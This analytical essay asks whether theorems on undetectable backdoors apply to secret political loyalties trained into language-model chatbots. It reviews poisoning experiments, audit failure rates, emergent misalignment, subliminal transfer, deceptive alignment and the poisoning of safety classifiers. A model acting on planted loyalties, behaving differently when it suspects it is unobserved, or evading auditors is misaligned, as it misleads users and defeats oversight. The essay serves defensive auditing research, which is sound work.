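A trigger can be a situation instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested a model that favoured economic redistribution only when a user both claimed a link to the federal government and asked for a policy position, so no single word would expose the behaviour.

The method takes a clean public model, possibly from a different family, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Hardly any of these prompts will meet the hidden condition, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal processing without the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and reads the prompts where their activations differ most.

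The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts and scored how well the method ranked the relevant groups. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| Suspect model | Random ranking | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Favours redistribution for federal users who ask about policy | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Sleeper agent with a deployment tag | 0.17 | 0.40 |

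The redistribution model stood out less than the Harry Potter model. On prompts that met its condition, the differences in activations were about 7 standard deviations above normal, compared with 204 for the Harry Potter model. On prompts that nearly met the condition, the differences were almost 4 standard deviations above normal, so an auditor could notice the topic without finding the exact condition.

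An auditor can use the ranking without knowing the trigger or the behaviour, but some prompts will rank highest even for a clean model, so the auditor still has to judge whether the top prompts indicate an implanted disposition. The AI model that generated the prompts hadn't been told that any triggers existed, but the researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain them. If a political slant were tied to an obscure local issue, the collection might contain no prompts close to that issue.

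Haselhorst and colleagues also tried the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on one of their backdoored models and found only weak signs that the model had memorised its poisoned data. Models may therefore leak much less of their poisoned data when it teaches a behaviour that takes many forms than when it repeats a fixed phrase.

### Loyalty to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested a disposition close to the one an insider might want. They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. The models encouraged users to take extreme action if the users held extreme views that would help this politician when acted on, and otherwise behaved normally.

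The training data contained about 60,000 invented conversations. Some showed the loyalty, and others showed refusals in similar conversations that involved a different politician or lacked the condition. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of those that nearly met it and at most 1% of those about other politicians. A model trained without the refusals also encouraged extreme action in 19% of conversations about other politicians, so an attacker who left out the refusals would give an auditor more to find.

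Auditors could query the models but not inspect their weights. They used five prompting techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer. They collected 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge.

| What the auditor knows | Detection rate on the three main models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
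| The condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 0% to 17%, depending on the technique |

The untampered models gave no false positives after the researchers checked the answers by hand. With only thirty answers per technique, a true detection rate of almost 10% could still have produced no hits. The automated auditor Petri also failed to distinguish loyal models from clean ones in the first three cases.

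Petri had a different problem when it was given both the politician and the condition. It elicited the behaviour in 40% of its conversations with the loyal 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the untampered model of the same size gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. An auditor who tested only the suspect model could not have told that such answers were normal for it, so the reference distribution matters as much here as it does in the formal definitions.

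Lamerton and Roger suggest trying many politicians and comparing the results. When the auditor fully knew the condition, the five techniques produced answers loyal to the real politician 18% of the time and to four others 4% to 8% of the time. But with 100 possible politicians, 50 possible conditions and 20 audits for each pair, an auditor would need 100,000 audits. The researchers did not try probes or other tools that use the weights, so their failures apply only to auditors limited to asking questions.

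### How many examples does it take?

Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor with a fixed trigger during the initial training of models with up to 13 billion parameters. The number stayed nearly constant as models and their datasets grew, so the poisoned share of the data shrank. They saw a similar pattern in fine-tuning.

Lamerton and Roger trained a fixed-phrase backdoor into the 7-billion-parameter model for comparison. The backdoor went from rarely working to always working in fewer than 900 examples. At around 1,000 examples, it also misfired on 21% of inputs without the trigger, and that rate fell to 1% only after 16,000 examples. The loyalty needed all 60,000 examples to reach 70%. Dispositions don't always need that many, since Sheshadri and colleagues implanted theirs with 3,000 demonstrations.

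The more examples there are in the data, the more chances an auditor has to find one. Lamerton and Roger diluted the loyalty data with ordinary conversations, which left the loyalty largely intact. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mixture.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations given the highest rating | Of these, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
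| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger call this reliable, and one correct alarm could be enough to start an investigation. But each sample also produced two false alarms. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered among 10 million, a sample of 100 would include a poisoned one only 0.25% of the time. Checking all 10 million at the same false-alarm rate would flag about 200,000 innocent documents. Encouragement of political violence is also easy to recognise. Mild favouritism is harder to spot, and a reader would find nothing to flag in number lists like those used in subliminal learning.

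### Side effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can sometimes be detected because it also changes the model's behavior elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code written without any warning to the user. The model then gave hostile or otherwise harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. A tester who knew nothing about the insecure code could have noticed the change in an ordinary conversation, but could not have identified the cause from it.

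A trigger can hide these side effects too. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger, its harmful answers to other questions also almost always came after the trigger.

Other backdoors have caused side effects that appear without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that some of their backdoored models scored very differently from clean ones on tests of truthfulness, and that some became unusually easy to jailbreak. They treat such a model as suspicious even if nobody can find its trigger. This method works best for backdoors that switch off safety training. Training examples that praise one party contain nothing as extreme as insecure code or harmful instructions, so they may not cause comparable side effects.

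### When a search finds nothing

The more often a search finds hidden behaviours in tampered models, the more it should reassure an auditor when it finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that the search never flags a clean model.

| If the search works as well as | Tampered models found | Chance of a hidden behaviour after a failed search |
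|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner on fixed phrases | 88% | 1.3% |
| The best AuditBench tool | 58% | 4.5% |
| The average AuditBench tool on the hardest models | 22% | 8.0% |
| Prompting for a loyalty to an unknown politician | 0% | 10% |

These figures apply only if the suspect model resembles the ones in the experiment. Khilar's method found every trigger until the attacker trained against it, and then it found none. An auditor who didn't know this would have wrongly taken a failed search as evidence that the model had no trigger. Even if every method in the table failed completely, that would not show that a disposition is undetectable in the cryptographic sense, which requires that every efficient test fail.

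A search that finds nothing is much more informative about broad dispositions than about rare ones. If a model shows no lean across 1,000 matched political questions, an auditor can put a fairly tight limit on any lean that ordinary users would encounter. The same test gives little information about a lean that appears in 1 conversation in 10,000. A sample of 3,000 random conversations would have only about a 26% chance of including such a lean, but a model that held a million conversations a day would show it about 100 times daily.

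## Which premises of the theorems hold for a trained disposition?

A better search might find a hidden disposition that every known search misses. The undetectability theorems would rule that out, but only for models that satisfy their premises. Snoogle satisfied them by writing the classifier's weights or drawing its random numbers. By contrast, an employee might add 3,000 conversations to the fine-tuning data of a company's chatbot, hoping to make it favour one political party.

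### What the employee controls

Lecture notes from MIT define an undetectable backdoor by comparing honest training with a backdoored version that also returns a key. The attacker runs all of the backdoored version. Goldwasser and colleagues call this attacker a malicious learner because the client has handed over all of the training.

The employee only supplies text, and other people's code trains the model on it. That code will not write a signature verifier into the network or replace a layer's random numbers with samples from a Gaussian pancakes distribution. None of the proofs covers an attacker with so little control, except in artificial cases such as a network that copies part of its dataset into frozen weights. An employee with more access would have control closer to that of Snoogle, the malicious training provider.

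| The insider can | Construction this makes possible | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Add training examples | None with a proof for ordinary training | Someone recognises the examples |
| Replace the random numbers | Cosine features or a planted vector, if training leaves that layer frozen | Generating the numbers again from a logged seed |
| Edit the finished weights | A signature verifier | A mismatch with the weights that training produced |

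The last column depends on good records. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) suggest that developers log the weights, random seeds and data batches at each training step. They also want companies to check regularly that the hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the model being served matches that of the approved one. They expect storage to be a major obstacle. One copy of a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving a copy at each of 100,000 steps would take 14 petabytes.

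Seeds take up almost no space and protect well against the random-feature backdoors. A standard generator turns one seed into all the Gaussian numbers a layer needs, so an auditor can rerun it and compare its output with the layer's numbers. Even an insider who picks the seed gains little, because the generator still produces the numbers, and the insider has to replace them to plant the backdoor. In the main Python test of the cosine backdoor, which had 1,200 features, the chance that a given seed would put every feature within 0.1 of a half-integer for a given key is about 10⁻⁸³⁹.

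This check covers only the initial draw. Banerjee and Aarne point out that training a large model is not deterministic, so an auditor who repeats the whole run will get somewhat different weights and may struggle to rule out tampering.

People outside the company have even less control than the employee. They can publish text and hope that a developer collects it. *Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies* notes that such attackers see little of what happens in training, and concludes that they could probably plant only basic backdoors.

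### No agreed distribution of clean chatbots

Honest training of a cosine network follows a short procedure, so everyone can agree on the distribution of clean models. A company trains its chatbot once, using data, code and many small decisions that no other company shares, and there is no agreed distribution of the chatbots it might have produced. Without one, the claim that no efficient test can tell a tampered chatbot from a clean one has no definite meaning, so the proofs don't apply.

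The missing distribution also makes the auditor's job harder. Lamerton and Roger could measure their models' loyalty to a politician because they had the original models. They define loyalty as the increase over the original in the probability of outputs that favour the politician. On ordinary conversations, the tampered models differed from the originals by less than 0.006 nats per token (one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7).

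At 0.004 nats per token, 1,000 tokens drawn from the original model would typically favour it over the tampered one by odds of about 55 to 1, so anyone with both models could tell them apart using a page or two of text. But harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's probabilities, so a difference of this size is not evidence of tampering. Lamerton and Roger kept the difference small by adding a penalty to the training objective, which the employee couldn't do, although mixing in ordinary conversations might have a similar effect.

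Developers can also produce a suspicious disposition without meaning to. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes how Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions in July 2025. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of its own origins. An auditor who found the same behavior in another model could not conclude that someone had planted it.

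One way around the problem is to compare the model with itself. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an essay on models that covertly serve a particular person or organisation, suggests checking whether a model's attitude to one actor falls outside the usual variation in its attitudes to actors in general. Suppose a chatbot's ratings of 100 comparable politicians follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, and one politician scores 10 points above the average. The chance of a score that high by luck is about 0.04% if the auditor already suspected that politician, but about 4% if the auditor picked out the highest of the 100 scores afterwards.

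This comparison doesn't require a clean chatbot, but it works best for detecting loyalty to one person. If the employee's data raised the ratings of half the politicians, the average would rise too, and each of them would stand out less. A politician may also stand out for innocent reasons, such as favourable press coverage in the original training data.

### How often does the disposition show?

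A cryptographic backdoor must be so rare in ordinary inputs that no feasible amount of sampling would reveal it. If a disposition shows in a share p of the conversations an auditor can test, then n independent conversations include at least one example with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 95%. For small p, a 95% chance always takes about 3/p conversations.

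| Share of conversations, p | Chance of an example in 3,000 | Conversations for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0003% | 3 billion |
| 2⁻¹²⁸, as for a random 128-bit code | About 10⁻³³% | About 10³⁹ |

Automated tests could perhaps cover a few million conversations, but three billion would be very expensive, and 10³⁹ is impossible. In practice, random testing would therefore be very unlikely to find a disposition that shows once in a billion conversations, even though its probability p doesn't shrink as the definition of undetectability requires.

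The auditor must also recognise the behaviour. If they notice only one example in five, p falls from 0.001 to 0.0002, and the chance of catching anything in 3,000 conversations drops from 95% to 45%. False alarms are also a problem. Lamerton and Roger used an AI judge to identify loyal answers and checked it by hand on 50 conversations. It made five errors, all of them false alarms. A judge would probably do better on ordinary conversations, but even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 30 false alarms in 3,000 conversations, alongside three real examples.

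If the favouritism is mild, one conversation can't prove it, because clean chatbots also praise the party now and then. The auditor has to count such answers and compare the total with what a clean chatbot would give, which again requires a reference distribution.

Rarity also limits what the attacker can achieve. If a chatbot holds a million conversations a day, a disposition that appears in one conversation in a billion would show up about once every three years. Snoogle avoids this problem because Activate produces a triggered input whenever a customer pays. The employee wants to influence many voters who know nothing about the plan, so the favouritism has to appear in ordinary conversations, where an auditor can sample it. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic ideological bias the least worrying form of tampering because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily.

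I think the theorems most clearly fail to apply to a broad disposition, such as a chatbot's political lean. The auditor may still be unable to say who caused the lean, but a user can stop relying on the chatbot for political advice without knowing that.

### A secret string and a situation

An attacker with a backdoor key can trigger a behaviour often in real use while keeping it out of tests. A disposition without a key can be common in real use and absent from tests only if the model itself distinguishes the two.

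In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Tom Davidson describes a "non-password" secret loyalty, in which a model always pursues a hidden goal and uses its own understanding of the situation to decide how. Such a model might act only when it concluded that it was in deployment and nobody was watching.

The model can only infer that it is deployed from its input, which an auditor can often copy. Replaying 3,000 logged conversations with real users, for example, would give the model the same evidence it had the first time. A signing key is a very different kind of secret, because an auditor who reads the whole verifier still can't forge a signature.

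Some situations are harder to copy in a test, which might lack a working payment system, months of history with one user, or news from after the date of the audit. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that inserts vulnerabilities only when its input contains both the conventions of American software and a company name or government string that never appears in the developer's tests. Here, the auditor lacks information rather than computing power. The company or agency could meet both conditions by running the model on its own code, and the theorems don't rule this out.

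A model would also have to recognize tests almost perfectly to hide a disposition as well as a cryptographic key hides a backdoor. Suppose the disposition shows in 1% of real conversations, and the model mistakes 1% of tests for real use. The disposition then appears in 1 test in 10,000, and a sample of 3,000 tests has about a 26% chance of catching it. To lower the rate to one in a billion, the model could mistake only 1 test in 10 million for real use. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* rightly warns that models can detect when someone is evaluating them, but a model that detects most tests would still show the disposition far more often than one time in a billion.

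The object of the loyalty is also fairly easy to guess. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that only so many governments, companies and powerful people could plausibly want such a model, so auditors can list them. Even 100 people and 50 conditions give only 5,000 combinations, equivalent to a key of about 12 bits. However, the essay notes that each check takes a lot of work. Testing a candidate trigger takes one query, while testing for loyalty takes many prompts in different contexts and then an analysis to separate real favouritism from noise.

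### Models that exist and models that training finds

The theorems prove that models with undetectable backdoors exist and that someone with enough control can build them, but not that ordinary training will produce one. Michael Kim, one of the researchers behind the 2022 paper, made a similar point in IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, saying that the result means any model could have a backdoor, not that every model does.

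How hard a number is to factor depends on how it was chosen. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm for ordinary computers can factor the product of two large, randomly chosen primes. But finding a factor of a random whole number is often easy, because half of all whole numbers are even. Similarly, Snoogle chooses weights that hide the backdoor, while fine-tuning adjusts weights to fit the data, and nothing in that process favours weights that are hard to inspect.

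The same gap appears in the defendability game, in which a defender must recognise a trigger at run time. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* explains that its "attacker" is shorthand for every possible data distribution and every pair of functions. The result about circuits therefore means that, for each efficient defender, some pair of circuits defeats it. The employee's fine-tuning run draws from its own distribution of models, which may be much easier for a defender. Several experiments suggest that this is often so, because some trained backdoors left strong traces in a model's activations or weights. But those experiments covered particular models and don't prove that all poisoned training leaves such traces.

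The theorems also assume that the attacker can produce the intended behaviour, which is uncertain for a sophisticated loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists this ability as one of three conditions that must hold at the same time before a secret loyalty could cause catastrophic harm.

### Training as the attacker

The Alignment Research Center applied the theorems to deceptive alignment, which involves no human attacker. Hilton calls inputs with clues that training is over "defection triggers". A deceptive system acts almost exactly like a trustworthy one during training but very differently on these inputs, so it resembles a backdoored model. An implanted disposition fits the same pattern, with some differences.

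| In the backdoor game | In deceptive alignment | For a disposition implanted through data |
|---|---|---|
| Original function | Robustly aligned model | Chatbot trained without the employee's examples |
| Backdoored function | Deceptively aligned model | Chatbot trained with them |
| Trigger | Defection trigger | The condition for the behaviour, if it has one |
| Attacker | The ordinary training process | The employee, acting through the data |

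Treating training as an attacker is a worst-case assumption. Hilton describes the difficulty with it: an attacker without any limits always wins, but any particular limit may be unrealistic. The game limits the attacker by drawing the trigger at random. He draws four conclusions:

1. In the worst case, no efficient method can tell from the model alone whether it is deceptively aligned.
2. Detecting the moment when a model's deception is triggered, or altering the model to remove the deception, may be possible in practice using regularisation, which favours more ordinary functions. Success depends on the kind of regularisation.
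3. In the worst case, no efficient method can detect that moment.
4. Information about how the model was trained could perhaps make detection feasible, even in the worst case.

The second conclusion starts from an argument that deception must be rare, because training would correct the bad behaviour if the deceptive and trustworthy models disagreed often. Suppose a network has 7 billion parameters and trains on 20 tokens per parameter, or 140 billion in total. If the two models disagreed on one token in 7 billion, the training data would include about 20 disagreements. The defender needs a disagreement rate below roughly one in 7 billion to win the game by retraining and voting, at least with unlimited computing time.

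Hilton then gives reasons to doubt that this defence would work. A real defection trigger depends on the model's reasoning, so it is not random. Retraining could also bring back the deception, since a similar training process caused it. Many forms of regularisation might even favour deceptive models, if pursuing a goal across many situations is a deeper and more general strategy than following narrow rules.

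The employee's case reverses two of these points. Training rewards the planted disposition instead of correcting it, so the only reason for it to be rare is that the employee wants to hide it. The disposition also comes from a particular set of examples, so if the company found and removed them, retraining from clean starting weights would probably not bring it back. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer* makes the same distinction between deliberately inserted loyalties and motives that arise by accident in training.

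### "Punctured and obfuscated"

The proof behind the third conclusion uses a pseudorandom function that the attacker punctures at the trigger and then obfuscates. Hilton thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but he finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense. The network might make exceptions for a few inputs, and its workings might be too tangled for researchers to find those exceptions. Most trained networks are already largely unreadable to people.

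Informal obfuscation is a good reason for caution, but unlike the theorem's cryptographic obfuscation, it isn't guaranteed to defeat every efficient algorithm. It has so far kept people from understanding whole networks, but finding one change to a network is much easier. For example, the weight lens of Amjith and colleagues found implanted preferences in models that nobody fully understands.

I think Hilton's fourth conclusion is the most useful for the employee's case. The company already has the data, the code and usually the starting weights. Together, these are the closest equivalent to the attacker's key in the circuit construction. But the attacker's key gives an exact test, while someone at the company would still have to work out which of a million training conversations matter.

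Hilton proposes changes that would bring the game closer to this situation. The function could be learned from a dataset, and the attacker could alter a fraction of the examples. The attacker might have a limited computing budget, or the defender might see every step of the attacker's computation. An impossibility proof under all these rules would be much more relevant to the employee's case than the current one is.

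*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* also offers some hope for the defence that samples functions close to the suspect one. This defence needs one sample instead of many retrained models, and the defender could approximate it by adding Gaussian noise to the suspect model's parameters. The paper suggests that this might even detect strange behaviour already present in the original function. But if a chatbot has a broad lean, small random changes to its weights would probably leave that lean much the same.

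### What distillation drops and what it keeps

Distilling a new chatbot from an old one's answers should copy a broad disposition but not a backdoor with a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one in a billion ordinary prompts, a training set of 100,000 such prompts has only a 0.01% chance of containing it.

If the old chatbot favours the party in 5% of its answers, about 5,000 training examples will show the lean. Nothing marks these answers as undesirable, so the new chatbot learns them along with everything else. Training several chatbots and taking a majority vote doesn't help, because they all learn from the same biased answers. A disposition that shows in 0.1% of answers would appear in about 100 examples, and whether that is enough for the new chatbot to learn it would depend on how easy it is to learn.

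Distillation can also copy a disposition that no example displays, as in subliminal learning. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend recording which model generated each synthetic example.

Changing to a different family of models may not stop a disposition from passing through training data. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which Draganov and colleagues (2026) told a Gemma 3 model to love the United Kingdom, had it write short answers to general questions, and removed every open reference to the country. Other models, including GPT-4.1, still became more favourable to the United Kingdom after training on these answers. The effect survived when another model rewrote every example, and when an AI judge that had been told exactly how the attack worked tried to filter the data. Direct questions to the trained models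 sometimes revealed the bias, though less reliably when the attackers had tied it to a trigger.

Distillation is likely to remove a backdoor with a rare trigger, because the trigger will probably not be sampled. Removal is not guaranteed, though, because Dubiński and colleagues found that subliminal transfer might carry a backdoor too.

### The case for applying the theorems

Recent writing on secret loyalties relies mainly on experiments. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* doesn't discuss the undetectability theorems, and *AI Integrity* doesn't cite them. The Alignment Research Center has made the most explicit attempt to connect the theorems to dispositions.

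The theorems apply directly to an insider who can edit weights. The forgery argument for the signature backdoor doesn't depend on what the model does after it accepts a signature. A loan model could give a single wrong decision, or a chatbot could take on a complex disposition, such as serving one politician for the rest of the conversation. As long as a signature activates the behaviour, nobody limited to queries could efficiently find it without the signing key. An inspector with the weights might still find the verifier.

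The theorems also imply that, if the lattice assumptions hold, no efficient program can reliably tell from an arbitrary network's weights whether someone has planted a backdoor, because it would fail on the cosine networks. Anyone who offers a detector for chatbots must therefore explain why backdoors are easier to detect in chatbots. Shafi Goldwasser concludes in IEEE Spectrum that people can't blindly trust a model they didn't train themselves. This also applies to the employee's company, since it did not write all of its own training data.

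Banerjee and Aarne reach a similar view without using the theorems. They doubt that black-box tests would uncover even basic backdoors, and they recommend monitoring and restricting AI systems in use because we may never be able to be certain of a model's integrity.

### The case against

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* makes the most detailed case that secret loyalties have weaknesses that ordinary backdoors lack. An ordinary backdoor can respond automatically to a trigger, but a secretly loyal model has to represent whom it serves and what that person wants, notice opportunities, and judge the risk of getting caught. It may do this in every conversation, even when it decides not to act.

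This matters for the sampling calculation because a harmful action might occur once in a billion conversations, while the reasoning behind it occurs in nearly all of them. An auditor who could recognise that reasoning in the activations would need only a few samples. According to the essay, such methods are still aspirational. If the loyalty stays dormant until a password appears, the argument doesn't apply before then. It also might not apply to the employee's chatbot, which could have learned to praise the party without reasoning about the party's interests.

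A loyal model may also have to act in places developers can predict. To keep its influence, it must pass its loyalty on to later models, for example by altering their training data. Developers can closely watch the places where it could do this, even if they can't predict every other way it might help its principal, the person or organisation it serves. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* likewise argues that a model's loyalty to a specific principal gives defenders a practical starting point.

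The essay also argues that teaching a general goal probably takes more poisoned data than teaching a fixed response, which gives filters more chances to catch it. Banerjee and Aarne show that a filter gives little protection against a simple backdoor. If 250 documents must get past a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker needs to supply about 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of a dataset of 100 trillion. If a loyalty needed 60,000 documents of the same length, the attacker would have to supply about 69 billion tokens, or 0.07%. This comparison is rough because the 60,000 figure comes from Lamerton and Roger's experiment, which used that many conversations for fine-tuning.

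A commenter on the essay strongly disagreed that loyalty is hard to teach. The commenter argued that a language model has already learned what the Chinese Communist Party wants and how a secret supporter would behave, so training only has to connect that knowledge to a cue. The commenter cited an experiment in which Owain Evans's team fine-tuned a model on harmless-looking biographical details about Hitler that never named him. The model then answered as Hitler when a particular format appeared.

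The essay's author accepted that the model already has the knowledge, but replied that imitating a known person is different from planning on someone's behalf. Both agreed that experiments would have to settle how much data it takes to train a loyalty. Their disagreement matters less in the employee's case, because the chatbot only has to favour a party. Praising a party takes no planning, and most models' training data contains plenty of examples of it.

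The theorems assume that the distinguisher is honest, which favors auditors and may not be true in a real company. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites work by Bowers and colleagues (2026), who found that 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples could plant a backdoor in a safety classifier while reducing its robustness too little for red-teamers to notice. An employee who can add 3,000 conversations to the chatbot's training data may also be able to add 32 examples to the training data of the model that checks it.
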